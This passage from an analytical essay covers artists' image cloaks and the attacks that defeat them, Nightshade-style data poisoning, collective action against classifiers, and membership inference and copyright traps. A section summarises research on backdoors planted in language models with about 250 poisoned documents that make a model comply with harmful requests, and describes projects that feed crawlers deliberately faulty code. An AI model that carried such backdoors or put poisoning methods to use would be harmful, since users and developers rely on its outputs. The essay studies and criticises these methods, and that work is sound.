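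A later test gives a less favourable picture of StyleGuard. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared existing cloaks, including StyleGuard, on 300 artworks. It counted an artwork as protected if raters would judge about half of the resulting imitations to have lost the style or to be too distorted to use. After the purification that adds noise and enlarges the picture, the best single cloak at full strength protected 47 to 55 per cent of the artworks, depending on the measure. Kang and colleagues say it is still an open question which cloaks can resist such treatment. In this purification test the copier had only one artwork at a time, whereas a mimic often has several. Even so, a cloak that protects half of the artworks after a strong attack is still quite useful.

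Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, also address how long cloaking takes. Their program takes about a second per picture on a powerful graphics card, while eight older methods take between four seconds and 28 minutes. They trained it to produce cloaks that survive compression, resizing and added noise, which a copier can apply with almost no effort. A cloak can survive these changes more easily than it can survive a model that redraws the picture.

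Fawkes and Glaze were designed to mislead a model during training, but an image editor of 2026 can take a person from a single photograph and put them in a new scene without any training on their pictures. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloak against such editors. The cloak cut the success rate of edits with one leading editor, FLUX.2, from 81 to 3.3 per cent, and worked nearly as well on four of its variants. But even a version built to survive ordinary processing lost much of its effect when the team compressed and resized the pictures, as a social network might. Edits then succeeded 55 per cent as often as on unprotected pictures. Grebe and colleagues say that purification remains a much harder problem.

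All these cloaks may be improvements, and VETO shows that researchers can respond to a new kind of model. The second-mover argument still applies to all of them, because each was designed against methods that already existed. People who used earlier cloaks also cannot add the new protection to pictures that somebody has already saved.

### The defence of imperfect tools

Hönig and colleagues showed their results to the makers of the three tools before publication. The Glaze team thanked them and confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. It then released version 2.1 with extra protection against the attack and promised a stronger update. But it rejected what it took to be the paper's main message, that imperfect protection is worse than none.

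The team defends Glaze by comparing it to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are all imperfect but still leave people better off. Shawn Shan, who led the work on Glaze, made the same comparison in Cheddar's *Artists get creative to protect their work from generative AI*, while conceding that such tools are "far from future-proof". The team also argues that artists are being harmed every day, so a tool that someone eventually breaks can do a lot of good before then. It says most artists understand that the struggle is continuing, and will update their tools and reapply Glaze to their pictures. The team promises to be open with artists about the risks, and thinks its critics underestimate their resilience.

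The team also argues in its reply that removing a cloak damages the picture. It compares the attack to firing many small pellets at a picture and having a model fill in the holes. Removing more of the cloak also removes more of the original brushwork, and with it the style that the mimic wanted. The damage is worst for textured and high-contrast art and pictures of faces, and least for flat, smooth styles, which are therefore the easiest to copy. The team had first tested its own version of the attack. When Hönig and colleagues shared their code, the team acknowledged that the shared version produced better pictures.

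Security tools can be useful without being perfect, as the comparison with spam filters suggests, but the comparison is misleading in two respects. When a spam filter misses a message, only that message gets through, and the next update will protect later mail, whereas breaking a cloak removes the protection from every picture that relied on it. Spam filter users can also judge how well the filter works by the spam they receive, but an artist usually cannot see whether a mimic's model has failed. Applying Glaze again helps against mimics who have not yet collected the pictures, but not against those who already have them, and as few as 18 works can be enough for mimicry.

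The claim about lost detail is plausible and consistent with the results of Kang and colleagues, since much of the apparent protection in their test may have been damage from the purification. Why the imitation is bad makes no difference to the artist. But in Hönig and colleagues' main study, which used Glaze 1.1.1, people judged both quality and style and the scores were similar, so the damage was not enough to spoil most copies. For version 2.1, the Glaze team's reply offers sample pictures instead of a survey, so nobody can compare it with the 40 per cent figure.

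The two sides are closer than the reply suggests. Hönig and colleagues say that perturbations cannot "reliably" protect artists, and that a tool which misleads people about its strength may leave them worse off than no tool. They do not say that nobody should release an imperfect one. The team behind LightShed shares part of each view. Team member Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi told the University of Cambridge that the group saw its attack as "a chance to co-evolve defenses", which assumes that better cloaks are worth making.

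### Copiers who do not bother

A company that collects billions of pictures may not care about the few that have cloaks. Even if cloaks are easy to remove, someone has to decide to do it, and the computation costs money at that scale. On this view, a cloak still protects against most companies, though not against one determined to remove it.

A copier can defeat a cloak without trying. An operator who upgrades to MagFace for better accuracy also gets past Fawkes, and a mimic who uses a different fine-tuning program partly defeats Glaze. Zhao and colleagues note that a user may weaken a protection just by choosing an editor that its designers did not expect, or through routine processing. Bulk collectors commonly resize and compress pictures, which weakens VETO considerably. So even if a company isn't trying to remove the cloak, the artist is protected only if the company's usual methods happen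 to leave it intact.

The effect of a surviving cloak in such a collection is also uncertain. The main tests of Glaze concern a mimic who fine-tunes a generator on one artist's works. In a collection of billions, one artist's pictures have much less influence, and uncloaked copies of the same works may be present. The cloak might still keep the model from linking the artist's name to the right style, but a result from 18 pictures is not enough to establish whether it would.

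Detection could help artists, though its inventors do not emphasise this. A company that can recognise cloaked pictures can strip the cloaks, but it could also discard the pictures, which is what many artists want. Discarding them is cheaper, and the company would lose little data. It might also see a cloak as a clear sign that the owner objects. But a company that wants a particular artist's work has a reason to strip the cloaks instead, and the easier that becomes, the less the company gains by respecting the objection.

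Companies sometimes change their behaviour when people complain. In March 2025 OpenAI released an image model that could imitate the style of the Japanese animation studio Studio Ghibli. After wide public discussion, the company announced that it would block some requests for the styles of living artists. The University of Cambridge describes the episode but does not attribute any part of it to cloaks. Showing that cloaks change what companies do would require evidence from inside the companies, such as filtering rules, records of discarded pictures or court documents.

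### Artists who would have kept their work back

Radiya-Dixit, Hönig and Pleimling, each writing with colleagues, criticize cloaks for giving a "false sense of security", as does the LightShed team in TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025). The criticism is about misplaced trust, since a weak cloak that nobody trusts does little harm beyond slightly reducing picture quality.

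Whether a weak cloak does more harm than good depends on how people respond to it. Suppose an artist gains 2 units of value from showing a work online, would lose 10 if someone successfully mimicked it, and faces a 30 per cent chance of a competent attempt. Without a cloak, the expected loss is 3, so a cautious artist doesn't publish. If the artist believes a cloak defeats 90 per cent of attempts, the expected loss appears to fall to 0.3, and publishing looks worthwhile. But if the cloak defeats only 20 per cent, the expected loss is 2.4, and the artist ends up 0.4 worse off than by staying offline. An artist who would have published anyway gains 0.6 from the same cloak.

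With these invented numbers, the cloak does harm overall only if it draws in more than three artists for every two who would have published anyway. If it defeated more than a third of attempts, even the artists it drew in would gain. Imperfect protection can therefore be better than none, as the Glaze team argues, or worse, as its critics argue. But the critics' argument needs an extra premise about how many people change their behaviour and how wrong their beliefs are.

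Neither the critics of cloaking tools nor their makers have measured whether the tools lead people to publish more. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that some privacy-conscious people might now upload photographs they would never have uploaded before. Hönig and colleagues say that insecure tools may mislead artists in the same way, but their experiment tested pictures and did not follow artists. The Glaze team asserts that most artists know the protection will not last, but gives no figures. The best evidence so far is the original Glaze survey, which found that many artists were posting less or expected to. A trusted tool could evidently persuade many people to publish more, but the survey does not show that Glaze did so, or what happened to anyone it persuaded.

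A useful study would follow artists before and after they start using a cloak, record what they publish and ask what they think the cloak can do. Researchers could also tell a random half of them about the results of Hönig and colleagues. If those artists then published less than the others, the others were probably relying on the cloak too much. To find out whether cloaks deter copying, researchers could check whether artists who use cloaks are imitated less often than similar artists who do not on websites where people share fine-tuned image generators.

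Better information could reduce the harm even before anyone does such a study. Hönig and colleagues complained that artists had no way to check how vulnerable their work was, and Kang and colleagues partly addressed this with a program called PATINA. It makes a short trial cloak for a picture, predicts how well stronger cloaks would protect it, and warns the artist if none is likely to be good enough. For the purification that adds noise and enlarges the picture, it gave warnings for 48 per cent of the artworks when judged by one measure of style. Of the works with a warning, 33 per cent turned out to be protected, compared with 74 per cent of those without one. Artists could use the warnings to decide which works to keep offline, but a work without a warning may still be unprotected, and the predictions hold only for the kinds of purification the program was trained on.

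## Poisoning training data as deterrence and protest

A cloak is meant to protect one person and leave the model useful to everybody else. People can also poison training data to change what a model does for all its users. Some artists want to make it costly for companies to train on work they have not licensed. Groups of workers or customers want to steer a model that ranks or sorts them. Some opponents of AI want to damage AI systems in general. These aims require very different amounts of poisoned data and hurt different people if they succeed, so an argument that justifies one may not justify another.

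### How Nightshade corrupts a concept

Glaze works against people who copy one artist. Nightshade, from the same Chicago laboratory, is designed to damage the base model, the general-purpose generator that a company trains on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) begins with a crude form of poisoning, which adds pictures of cats captioned as dogs to the training data. A generator that learns from enough of these pairs draws a cat when someone asks for a dog. But anyone can see that the captions are wrong, and companies have programs that check whether captions match pictures. False captions would also mislead blind people who hear them through screen readers.

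Nightshade computes a perturbation that gives a picture of a dog features like those of a cat. The optimisation problem has the same form as Glaze's, except that the target is a picture of something else instead of the same scene in another style. People still see a dog, so the caption remains accurate, but the generator learns from the features and comes to connect the word "dog" with the look of a cat.

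This method takes far fewer pictures than the crude version. Ordinary pictures of dogs differ in breed, pose and lighting, so each changes the model's parameters in a slightly different direction, and the changes partly cancel out. The poisoned pictures all change the parameters in the same direction, because each one imitates a typical cat produced by an image generator.

Researchers had assumed that large image generators were practically immune to poisoning, because attacks on classifiers often needed 5 to 20 per cent of the training data, and even 1 per cent of a modern collection is millions of pictures. Shan and colleagues pointed out that an attack on one concept only has to outweigh the pictures of that concept. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million captioned pictures, about 0.1 per cent of the pictures are associated with the word "dog". More than 92 per cent of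 the nouns they checked are each associated with less than 0.04 per cent of the pictures, or fewer than 240,000.

### What the tests found

The team tested four generators in 2023. It trained one from scratch on a million captioned pictures. The others were Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, three leading open models of the time. The team updated each of these with 100,000 new pictures plus the poison, much as companies update their own models. It attacked 121 concepts, including 91 kinds of object and 30 art styles. With 50 poisoned pictures, 70 to 80 per cent of the generated images no longer showed what the prompt asked for. With 200, more than 84 per cent failed. The crude version needed about 1,000 pictures to pass 90 per cent.

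The damage spread to related words. Poison aimed at "dog" also affected "puppy" and "husky", so users could not avoid it by rewording their prompts. Poison aimed at "fantasy art" changed images in the style of the fantasy painter Michael Whelan but not those in the style of van Gogh. After poisoning a model with 500 pictures, the team trained it further on 200,000 clean ones, and the attack still succeeded 84 per cent of the time. When the team poisoned 250 separate concepts in Stable Diffusion XL with 100 pictures each, the quality of all the model's images fell sharply, including images of concepts the team had not poisoned.

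These results may make the threat to a large company seem greater than it is. The 250 attacks added 25,000 poisoned pictures to 100,000 clean ones, so a fifth of the update was poisoned. The attacks on single concepts also competed with few clean pictures of the same concept. If "dog" was as common in the update as in LAION-Aesthetic, the update contained only about 100 clean pictures of dogs.

In the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, and was about 2 per cent of that number. LAION-Aesthetic has roughly 600,000 pictures for the word "dog", so at that rate a model trained on all of it would need 12,000 poisoned ones, and more if pictures of puppies and huskies count too. Artists could probably produce that many, since people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the first five days.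 But they would have to choose the same concept, and a company would have to collect the pictures and leave them in its training data. All four generators tested are several years old, so the tests cannot show how well Nightshade works on current ones.

### Whether poison deters companies

Ben Zhao of the Chicago laboratory told Communications of the ACM that Nightshade is meant to make training on unlicensed work too risky. Artists' alternatives are opt-out lists and requests to crawlers. The illustrator Eva Toorenent compares an opt-out to a burglar who says "if you ask nicely, we won't break into your house". Companies can also ignore both opt-out lists and crawler requests without anyone finding out.

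The threat depends on how hard it is to repair a poisoned model. Shan and colleagues argue that methods for removing part of what a model has learned do not work at this scale, so a company might have to return to an older version. The first version of Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000 to train, so losing a model would hurt a small company badly.

A company that fears poisoned data can buy a filter instead of licences, so poisoning cannot raise the cost of scraping by much more than the price of the cheapest filter that works. Shan and colleagues found that the filters available in 2023 worked poorly. Checking whether captions matched images caught only 47 per cent of the poisoned images, and removing those lowered the attack's success by less than 4 per cent. By 2025, a tool called LightShed could detect nearly all images poisoned with Nightshade.

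The Nightshade team anticipated this objection. If a company detects the poisoned pictures and discards them, the artist gets what they asked for, and Nightshade works as a "do-not-train" mark that companies obey out of self-interest. This is a good reply for artists who use Nightshade, but companies can still take other artists' work without paying. A good filter would therefore defeat the larger aim of pushing companies towards licences, even if it kept some artists' work out of the training data.

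A threat also has to be public to deter anyone. Shan and colleagues told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about Nightshade before publishing. This gave the companies time to prepare a filter, but it also gave them a reason to take the threat seriously. It is unknown whether the threat has changed what data any of them collects. Toorenent applies Glaze and Nightshade to every new work and says they give her "a sense of security today", though she expects the real solution to come from laws.

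### Steering a model as a group

People who depend on a platform usually don't want to break it. DoorDash delivery drivers ran a campaign called #DeclineNow, agreeing to turn down low-paying orders so that the company's algorithm would raise their pay. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) examines a similar idea for music, in which listeners coordinate their playlists so that a recommender suggests an under-represented artist more often. Changing one playlist has little effect, but a large enough group can shift the recommendations while leaving those of other users largely unchanged.

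Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large a group of users must be to influence a classifier through its training data. In their model, a firm trains a classifier on its users' data, and a share α of the users form a "collective". The members add a signal to their data, such as an unusual character in a résumé, and attach the label they want the classifier to learn. After training, anyone who adds the signal should receive that label, and the success rate *S* is the share who do. This is technically a backdoor, but Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" because the members are pursuing their own legitimate interests.

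If the firm's classifier always picks the likeliest label in its data, then

*S* ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ × Δ

Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal, and Δ measures how strongly that data contradicts the collective's label. Δ is the largest gap, among inputs with the signal, between the probability of the most likely label and that of the desired label. The collective's data supports its label with a weight of α, and the rest of the data opposes it with a weight of (1 − α) × ξ × Δ. The ratio of the opposing weight to α is an upper limit on how often the collective can fail.

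Suppose a site has 100,000 freelancers, one ordinary résumé in 1,000 contains the character, and Δ is 0.5. If 1,000 freelancers join the collective, α is 0.01 and the upper bound on the failure rate is 99 × 0.001 × 0.5, or about 0.05, so the collective succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time. The guarantee falls to about 50 per cent with 100 members and to almost zero with 50. It also falls to about 50 per cent if the collective has 1,000 members but one ordinary résumé in 100 contains the character.

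If nobody else uses the character, ξ is zero and the formula guarantees complete success to a group of any size. This guarantee assumes an optimal classifier, since a real model would be unlikely to learn a rule from one odd résumé. Hardt and colleagues use ε for the classifier's distance from the optimum, and they corrected this part of their analysis in 2024. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which ((1 − ε)Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε) replaces Δ. With ε at 0.1, the 1,000 freelancers are still guaranteed a success rate of 93 per cent.

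That figure is safe only if the model's imperfections are spread evenly over all inputs. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) also covers the case where they all fall on the signal. The collective's share must then exceed ε / (1 − ε), which is 11 per cent in this example. A group of 1 per cent would have no guarantee, so small groups depend on the firm to train its model well.

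A collective may instead want the model to ignore something, such as the length of a video or a sensitive personal trait. People who suffer discrimination usually need this kind of change, which is harder to achieve. Planting a new association is easy because little data contradicts it, but to remove an old one, the collective must outweigh everybody whose data supports it. Even if knowing the trait changes the probability of any label by no more than one percentage point, another formula from Hardt and colleagues shows that a 90 per cent guarantee that an optimal classifier will ignore the trait requires a sixth of all users.

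### The experiment on résumés

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing site. They trained a small language model to label each résumé with up to ten skills and occupations, such as web developer, and repeated the training more than 2,000 times with different collectives. Members of each collective inserted a rare symbol throughout their résumés. The team then added the symbol to every résumé in a separate test set and counted how often the model gave the label the collective wanted.

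When members could change both the text and the label, they consistently succeeded with less than 0.5 per cent of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10 per cent of the résumés that already had the desired label, which was 1 to 5 per cent of all the data. Even then, the model included the label among its predictions but did not reliably rank it first. Text-only groups did better after the team scrambled some of the other labels, as the theory predicts, because this weakened the competing evidence in the data. Both methods were less effective when the model was trained for less time.

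The second set of results is more relevant to most workers, since a freelancer can edit a résumé but often cannot decide how the site labels it. On a site with a million users, 50,000 people would have to follow the same instructions to reach 5 per cent. The firm could also delete odd symbols before training. The symbol helps anyone who uses it, qualified or not, so if the site uses the labels to decide whom to recommend, honest developers who have never heard of the symbol could lose work to people who are not developers.

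Getting people to join is a further problem, because those who stay out may benefit too. Hardt and colleagues suppose that a member gives up *c* to join and gains *S*, while an outsider gains a fraction γ of *S*. Joining is worthwhile if *S* − *c* > γ*S*, or *S* > *c* / (1 − γ). If *c* is 0.3 and outsiders get half the benefit, success must exceed 60 per cent for joining to be worthwhile. In the example with 100,000 freelancers, about 125 members can guarantee that much, so organisers must find about 125 people willing to join before it is worthwhile, after which everybody else gains by joining.

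### Groups that help or hinder one another

Later work no longer assumes that one perfectly organised group is acting alone. Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with members who made mistakes, such as using the wrong character. When 0.5 per cent of users took part and the errors affected both text and labels, the success rate could drop from nearly 100 per cent to below 60. A group half that size with 10 per cent of its members making mistakes did better than the larger group with 40 per cent making them. An organiser may therefore gain more from giving clear instructions than from recruiting more members.

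Separate groups can also undermine each other's efforts. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan et al., 2025) found that when two groups tried to associate the same signal with different labels, both did much worse. In one case, the groups interfered with each other even though they used different characters, perhaps because the model processed the characters similarly.

Battiloro and colleagues turn this into a general rule. Groups that plant the same association count as one large group, groups with unrelated signals each count alone, and equal groups that want different labels for the same signal cancel each other out. For example, if success takes 3 per cent of users, four groups of 1 per cent will succeed if they plant the same association but fail if they use unrelated signals. In their simulations, four similar-sized groups with a shared aim had an average guaranteed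 minimum success rate of 97 per cent, while similar groups with conflicting aims had almost no guarantee. They also trained real classifiers on artificial and US census data. The success rate was at least as high as the guaranteed minimum in 118 of 120 comparisons, although in more than a quarter of the set-ups that minimum was too low to guarantee any success.

A firm can also weaken a collective without meaning to. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. According to Battiloro and colleagues, *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) found that differential privacy can hinder collective action. Users may therefore have to choose between individual privacy and influence as a group.

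### Acting on a finished model

All these methods fail if the firm never retrains its model on the members' data. *Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) proposes a method for models that are already trained and serve some users worse than others. The members pool their queries and use the answers to train a copy of the model. They use the copy to compute one perturbation for each category that the model often gets wrong. Before submitting a picture, each member adds the perturbation for its category, which moves the model's output towards the correct answer.

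In tests on two datasets of everyday images and one of faces, modestly sized groups of users closed most of the accuracy gap between the badly served categories and the rest. Users who acted alone needed up to 308 times as many queries in total to match the group, and about 105 times as many once the group had reached its best accuracy. Pooling can start to save queries with as few as five to ten members.

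This is evasion rather than poisoning, and members avoid the main weakness of cloaking because they act after the operator has chosen a model. But query limits meant to stop people from copying the model would stop members too. The perturbation for a category also pushes a picture towards that category whether or not it belongs there, so the method corrects errors only if members choose the category honestly, and the platform cannot check that they do.

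### Poisoning AI as such

Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, has a much broader target. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the project asks website owners to feed AI companies' crawlers code containing deliberate errors. Its website cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings that machine intelligence threatens humanity and adds, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An unnamed insider told *The Register* that the members work for major US AI companies. The project promises a practically endless supply of poisoned data, but Landymore notes that it is unclear how many websites will take part or whether companies can easily filter the data out.

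Other groups spread false statements. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes r/poison, a forum on Reddit that started in January and had 46,000 followers by August. Such groups once got the AI search summary of DuckDuckGo, a search engine, to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, recalls that in February Google's AI summaries described a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath who wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) concerns a made-up web post about technology journalists that AI systems repeated. (The site belongs to Bruce Schneier, who helped write *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*.)

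These cases show that a false web page can affect products that millions of people use, but they are weak evidence that anyone has poisoned a model. An AI search summary draws on pages retrieved when someone asks a question. A false claim can therefore appear in the answer without having been in the training data, and it may disappear once the page is gone. To document poisoning, someone would have to show that a model repeats the falsehood without searching, or that it writes worse code than the same model trained without the poison. Nobody appears to have shown either for Poison Fountain or r/poison, and only the companies could easily run the second test.

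### Why a trigger is easier to plant than general damage

Activists often cite the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. One person could produce that many. The number of poisoned examples needed also stayed roughly constant in smaller experiments, in which a trigger made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. In the harmful-request experiment, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

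Damaging a model's general performance is harder than making it respond to a trigger phrase, and the bound on collective action helps to explain why. A made-up trigger phrase hardly occurs in ordinary text, so ξ is close to zero and nothing in the clean data contradicts the poison. Someone who wants a model to write bad code has to compete with all the good code in the training data. Nightshade is an intermediate case because it competes only with the clean pictures of one concept, and the amount of poison it needed grew with the amount of clean data.

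The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while the largest model in the study was trained on 260 billion. If making that model noticeably worse took 1 per cent of its training text, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would require about 1.5 million documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, but that would be only 0.27 per cent of one widely used training collection, and it would vandalise an encyclopaedia that people read.

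A hidden trigger is of little use as a protest either, because ordinary users would never set it off. An activist could choose a common phrase instead, but clean documents containing that phrase would counteract the poisoned ones, so the activist would need to plant more of them.

It is also uncertain whether a planted behaviour would survive in a commercial model. After the first stage of training, companies train a chatbot further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of this further training. They point out that whoever plants the poison has to act first, while the company can inspect both its data and its model afterwards. Someone who copies a cloaked picture has the same advantage of acting second.

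### Civil disobedience and self-defence

In April 2026 three researchers at Monash University defended some poisoning as civil disobedience in an article for The Conversation, which Stuff (2026) republished. They argue that people may break the law when lawful practices cause serious injustice, and that poisoning AI companies' data may be justified if the companies, with the state's approval, violate privacy and copyright or threaten safe work. They quote the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system", and compare poisoning with Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her seat on a bus.

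The comparison with Parks is not very close. Rawls described civil disobedience as a public appeal to the majority's sense of justice by people who accept the legal consequences. Parks acted in public and the police arrested her, whereas poison works only if the company does not notice it. A campaign can still be open about its poisoning when the files themselves are hard to spot. Nightshade's makers use their own names and warned the companies, so they are closer to Rawls's idea than a project whose members stay anonymous.

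Wilkowski doubts that poisoning counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. This seems right about the cat in the top hat, since the joke came with no demand and a company can correct the answer. It is less convincing about Nightshade, whose makers want companies to pay for licences, or about drivers who want better pay. Pi and colleagues distinguish between evading a system and contesting it. Poisoning becomes a way of contesting a system when the people behind it make a demand that the company could meet. The people behind Poison Fountain want machine intelligence to stop working, which no AI company is likely to grant.

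Self-defence is a better argument for artists. T.J. Thomson, who teaches visual communication, suggests seeing data poisoning as a response to an intrusion on the moral rights of artists and users. An artist who applies Nightshade changes only their own pictures, and a company that does not use them is not harmed. But the right to self-defence does not normally extend to hurting people other than the intruder. Many legal systems let householders lock their doors but not set a gun to fire at whoever opens them, partly because that person may not be a burglar.

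### Harm to other people

The Monash researchers concede that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist. They compare it to hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls, a protest that also affects the guests. The harm is more serious when users can't see the error. Someone who asks for a picture of a dog and gets a cat loses only a few seconds, but someone who asks for a program may not notice a hidden fault and may install it in a hospital, where it could harm patients who, like the programmer, have taken nobody's work. If Poison Fountain succeeded, it would therefore do more harm to bystanders than Nightshade would.

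Its members could reply that the harm is small compared with the danger to humanity that they want to prevent. But that justifies the harm only if poisoning reduces the danger. A company that finds that its data has been poisoned may slow down, or it may build better filters and carry on. A less reliable model is also not necessarily less dangerous.

Poisoned data is also likely to hurt small developers more than large ones. A large company can pay for filters, buy licences and reuse data it collected before the poison existed. A university group or start-up is more likely to download a public collection and trust it. This may not trouble Nightshade's makers, who say that larger companies have promised to respect websites' requests not to be crawled, while smaller ones have no incentive to. But some small developers do respect these requests, and they would still be harmed by poison in collections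 that others put together. If these developers gave up, artists would be left dealing with fewer, richer companies.

The kind of collective action that Hardt and colleagues study is easier to defend on these grounds because its participants want the service to keep working. It mostly harms rivals, such as musicians whose fans are less organised.

### Whether poisoning is legal

The legal position of people who poison data is unclear. The Monash researchers note that the European Union's AI Act requires measures to prevent and detect poisoning, but that such duties usually fall on developers rather than users. They think criminal penalties may apply under American or British computer misuse laws, and that interfering with a model would probably breach the company's terms of service.

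Legal liability for poisoning may depend largely on who sends the data to whom. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who knowingly transmits information and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. An artist who puts an altered picture on their own website can argue that they transmitted nothing to the AI company, which took the picture itself. That argument is weaker for someone who uploads poisoned data to a company's service after agreeing to its terms. It may also be weaker for a website owner who hides faulty code where only crawlers will find it, since this suggests an intention to harm the company.

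Intent is easier to prove against some groups than others. Poison Fountain openly says it wants to inflict damage, while an artist can say they only wanted companies to leave their pictures alone. A prosecutor or company would also have to show that a particular person's data caused the damage, which is difficult when a model learns from billions of files. An individual artist therefore seems unlikely to face a successful case, but a campaign organiser who has published the campaign's aims and instructions would be much easier to pursue.

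## Proving and hindering the copying of data and models

Cloaks and poison change what a model learns from someone's work, but they don't reveal whether a company has trained on it. A person who wants to sue or ask for payment needs evidence, and membership inference is an obvious way to look for it. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues developed the method as an attack on privacy in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). They tried it on models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, and one of their data sets held hospital discharge records. Such a test threatens the privacy of patients in those records, but it could help a novelist who suspects that a company has taken her book, if the result convinces a judge.

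### Why membership inference is weak evidence

The judge will want to know how often the test wrongly implicates a company. The null hypothesis is that the company trained its model without the book, and the novelist rejects it if the model's loss on the book is low enough. The false-positive rate is the probability that she rejects the null hypothesis when it is true. Unless she can show that this rate is small, a low loss proves little, because a model can also predict conventional prose well without having trained on it.

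Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody outside the company can establish the test's false-positive rate for a large commercial model. They imagine that the company has collected the book and tosses a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The false-positive rate is the share of models trained after a deletion that the test would still flag. Researchers can measure this for small models by training many of them without the book. The novelist can't do the same because she doesn't know the rest of the company's data or its training procedure, and she couldn't afford to repeat the training if she did.

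Other researchers have tried to make up for the missing model with comparison texts that the real model cannot have seen. Books published after its training mention later events, so the older book may be easier for the model to predict for that reason alone. Comparing texts from just before and just after the company stopped collecting data reduces this difference, but it helps only authors who published around that time. The company may also have copied their website months earlier, or continued collecting after the official date.

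Zhang and colleagues also argue against using unpublished drafts of the same book for comparison, though these look more promising. They imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained only on reviews and fan pages would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because publishing the book changed the rest of the training data in a way that an unpublished draft cannot.

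Even perfectly matched texts would not be enough to estimate the false-positive rate reliably. Suppose that half of all models trained without the novel would have a low loss on it by luck, while all of them would have a high loss on the comparison novels. The true false-positive rate would be 50 per cent, but the estimate from the comparison novels would be zero. Detecting this error would require more models, and there is only one.

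A company's lawyers could also attack the test by showing that it flags items that were not in the training data. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often mistake items very similar to a training item for the item itself. They describe an auditor who presents a positive result in court and loses credibility when the company reveals this. This weakness is serious for someone who must show that the company used one particular record, and perhaps less so for someone who only wants to show that it used something very similar.

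A positive result that falls short of proof may still be a reasonable ground for choosing which company to investigate. A court that can order the company to hand over a list of its training data does not need the test.

### Markers drawn at random

The difficulty disappears if the publisher plants something random before the company collects the data. Suppose a news site makes a list of 1,000 meaningless strings, draws one by lot and hides it in the code of an article, where a crawler will copy it but readers will not see it. Later, somebody measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them. If the model never saw the published string, that string is no different from the other 999, so it will come first one time in 1,000. In general, if there are *N* strings and the site counts any of the top *k* places as a success,

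false-positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*

The proof relies on the fact that at most *k* strings can occupy any model's top *k* places. The site drew its string without regard to the model, so the chance that it drew one of those is at most *k*/*N*. This chance comes from the site's draw, not from training, so nobody has to train a second model.

The draw has to be truly random, and the published string must not affect anything else in the training data. Zhang and colleagues think a random-looking string meets the second condition because it won't prompt reviews or fan fiction. The site should also deposit the list and the result of the draw with a third party, or the company could accuse it of choosing the string afterwards. Finally, the test requires access to the model's probabilities, which a company may not offer to the public.

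The figure of one in 1,000 is the probability that a publisher's string comes first by chance if the company took nothing, not the probability that the company is innocent. If 1,000 publishers each run such a test against a company that took nothing, one of them on average will see its string come first. A longer list easily makes such false positives rarer, and Zhang and colleagues suggest random nine-digit numbers, which allow a billion possibilities.

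Mapmakers used to draw streets that did not exist to catch copyists, and Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to a language model in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*. They inserted made-up sequences into randomly chosen books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. A model of this size does not naturally memorise much, and existing methods could not detect that it had trained on the books. Long traps repeated many times were detectable with an AUC of 0.75, which means that the test could tell a trap the model had seen from one it had not in about three out of four pairs, compared with half for guessing.

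That is a real effect in a deliberately hard case, but a result that holds three times in four would not satisfy a court about a single book. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the experiment also did not rank each trap against its alternatives, so it set no limit on false accusations. Repeating the trap is another weakness, because developers routinely delete duplicate passages before training. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore proposes "fuzzy" traps, which are varied versions of one sequence instead of exact copies. No trap helps with work that a company collected before the author set one.

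### Text that a model can recite

Even a newspaper that has planted nothing may be able to get a chatbot to reproduce its articles. Zhang and colleagues observe that the plaintiffs in lawsuits such as New York Times v. OpenAI and Getty Images v. Stability AI usually relied on such evidence, which is stronger than membership inference. In one example from the New York Times case, the model received the opening of an article about Russian bounties in Afghanistan and continued it in the newspaper's words.

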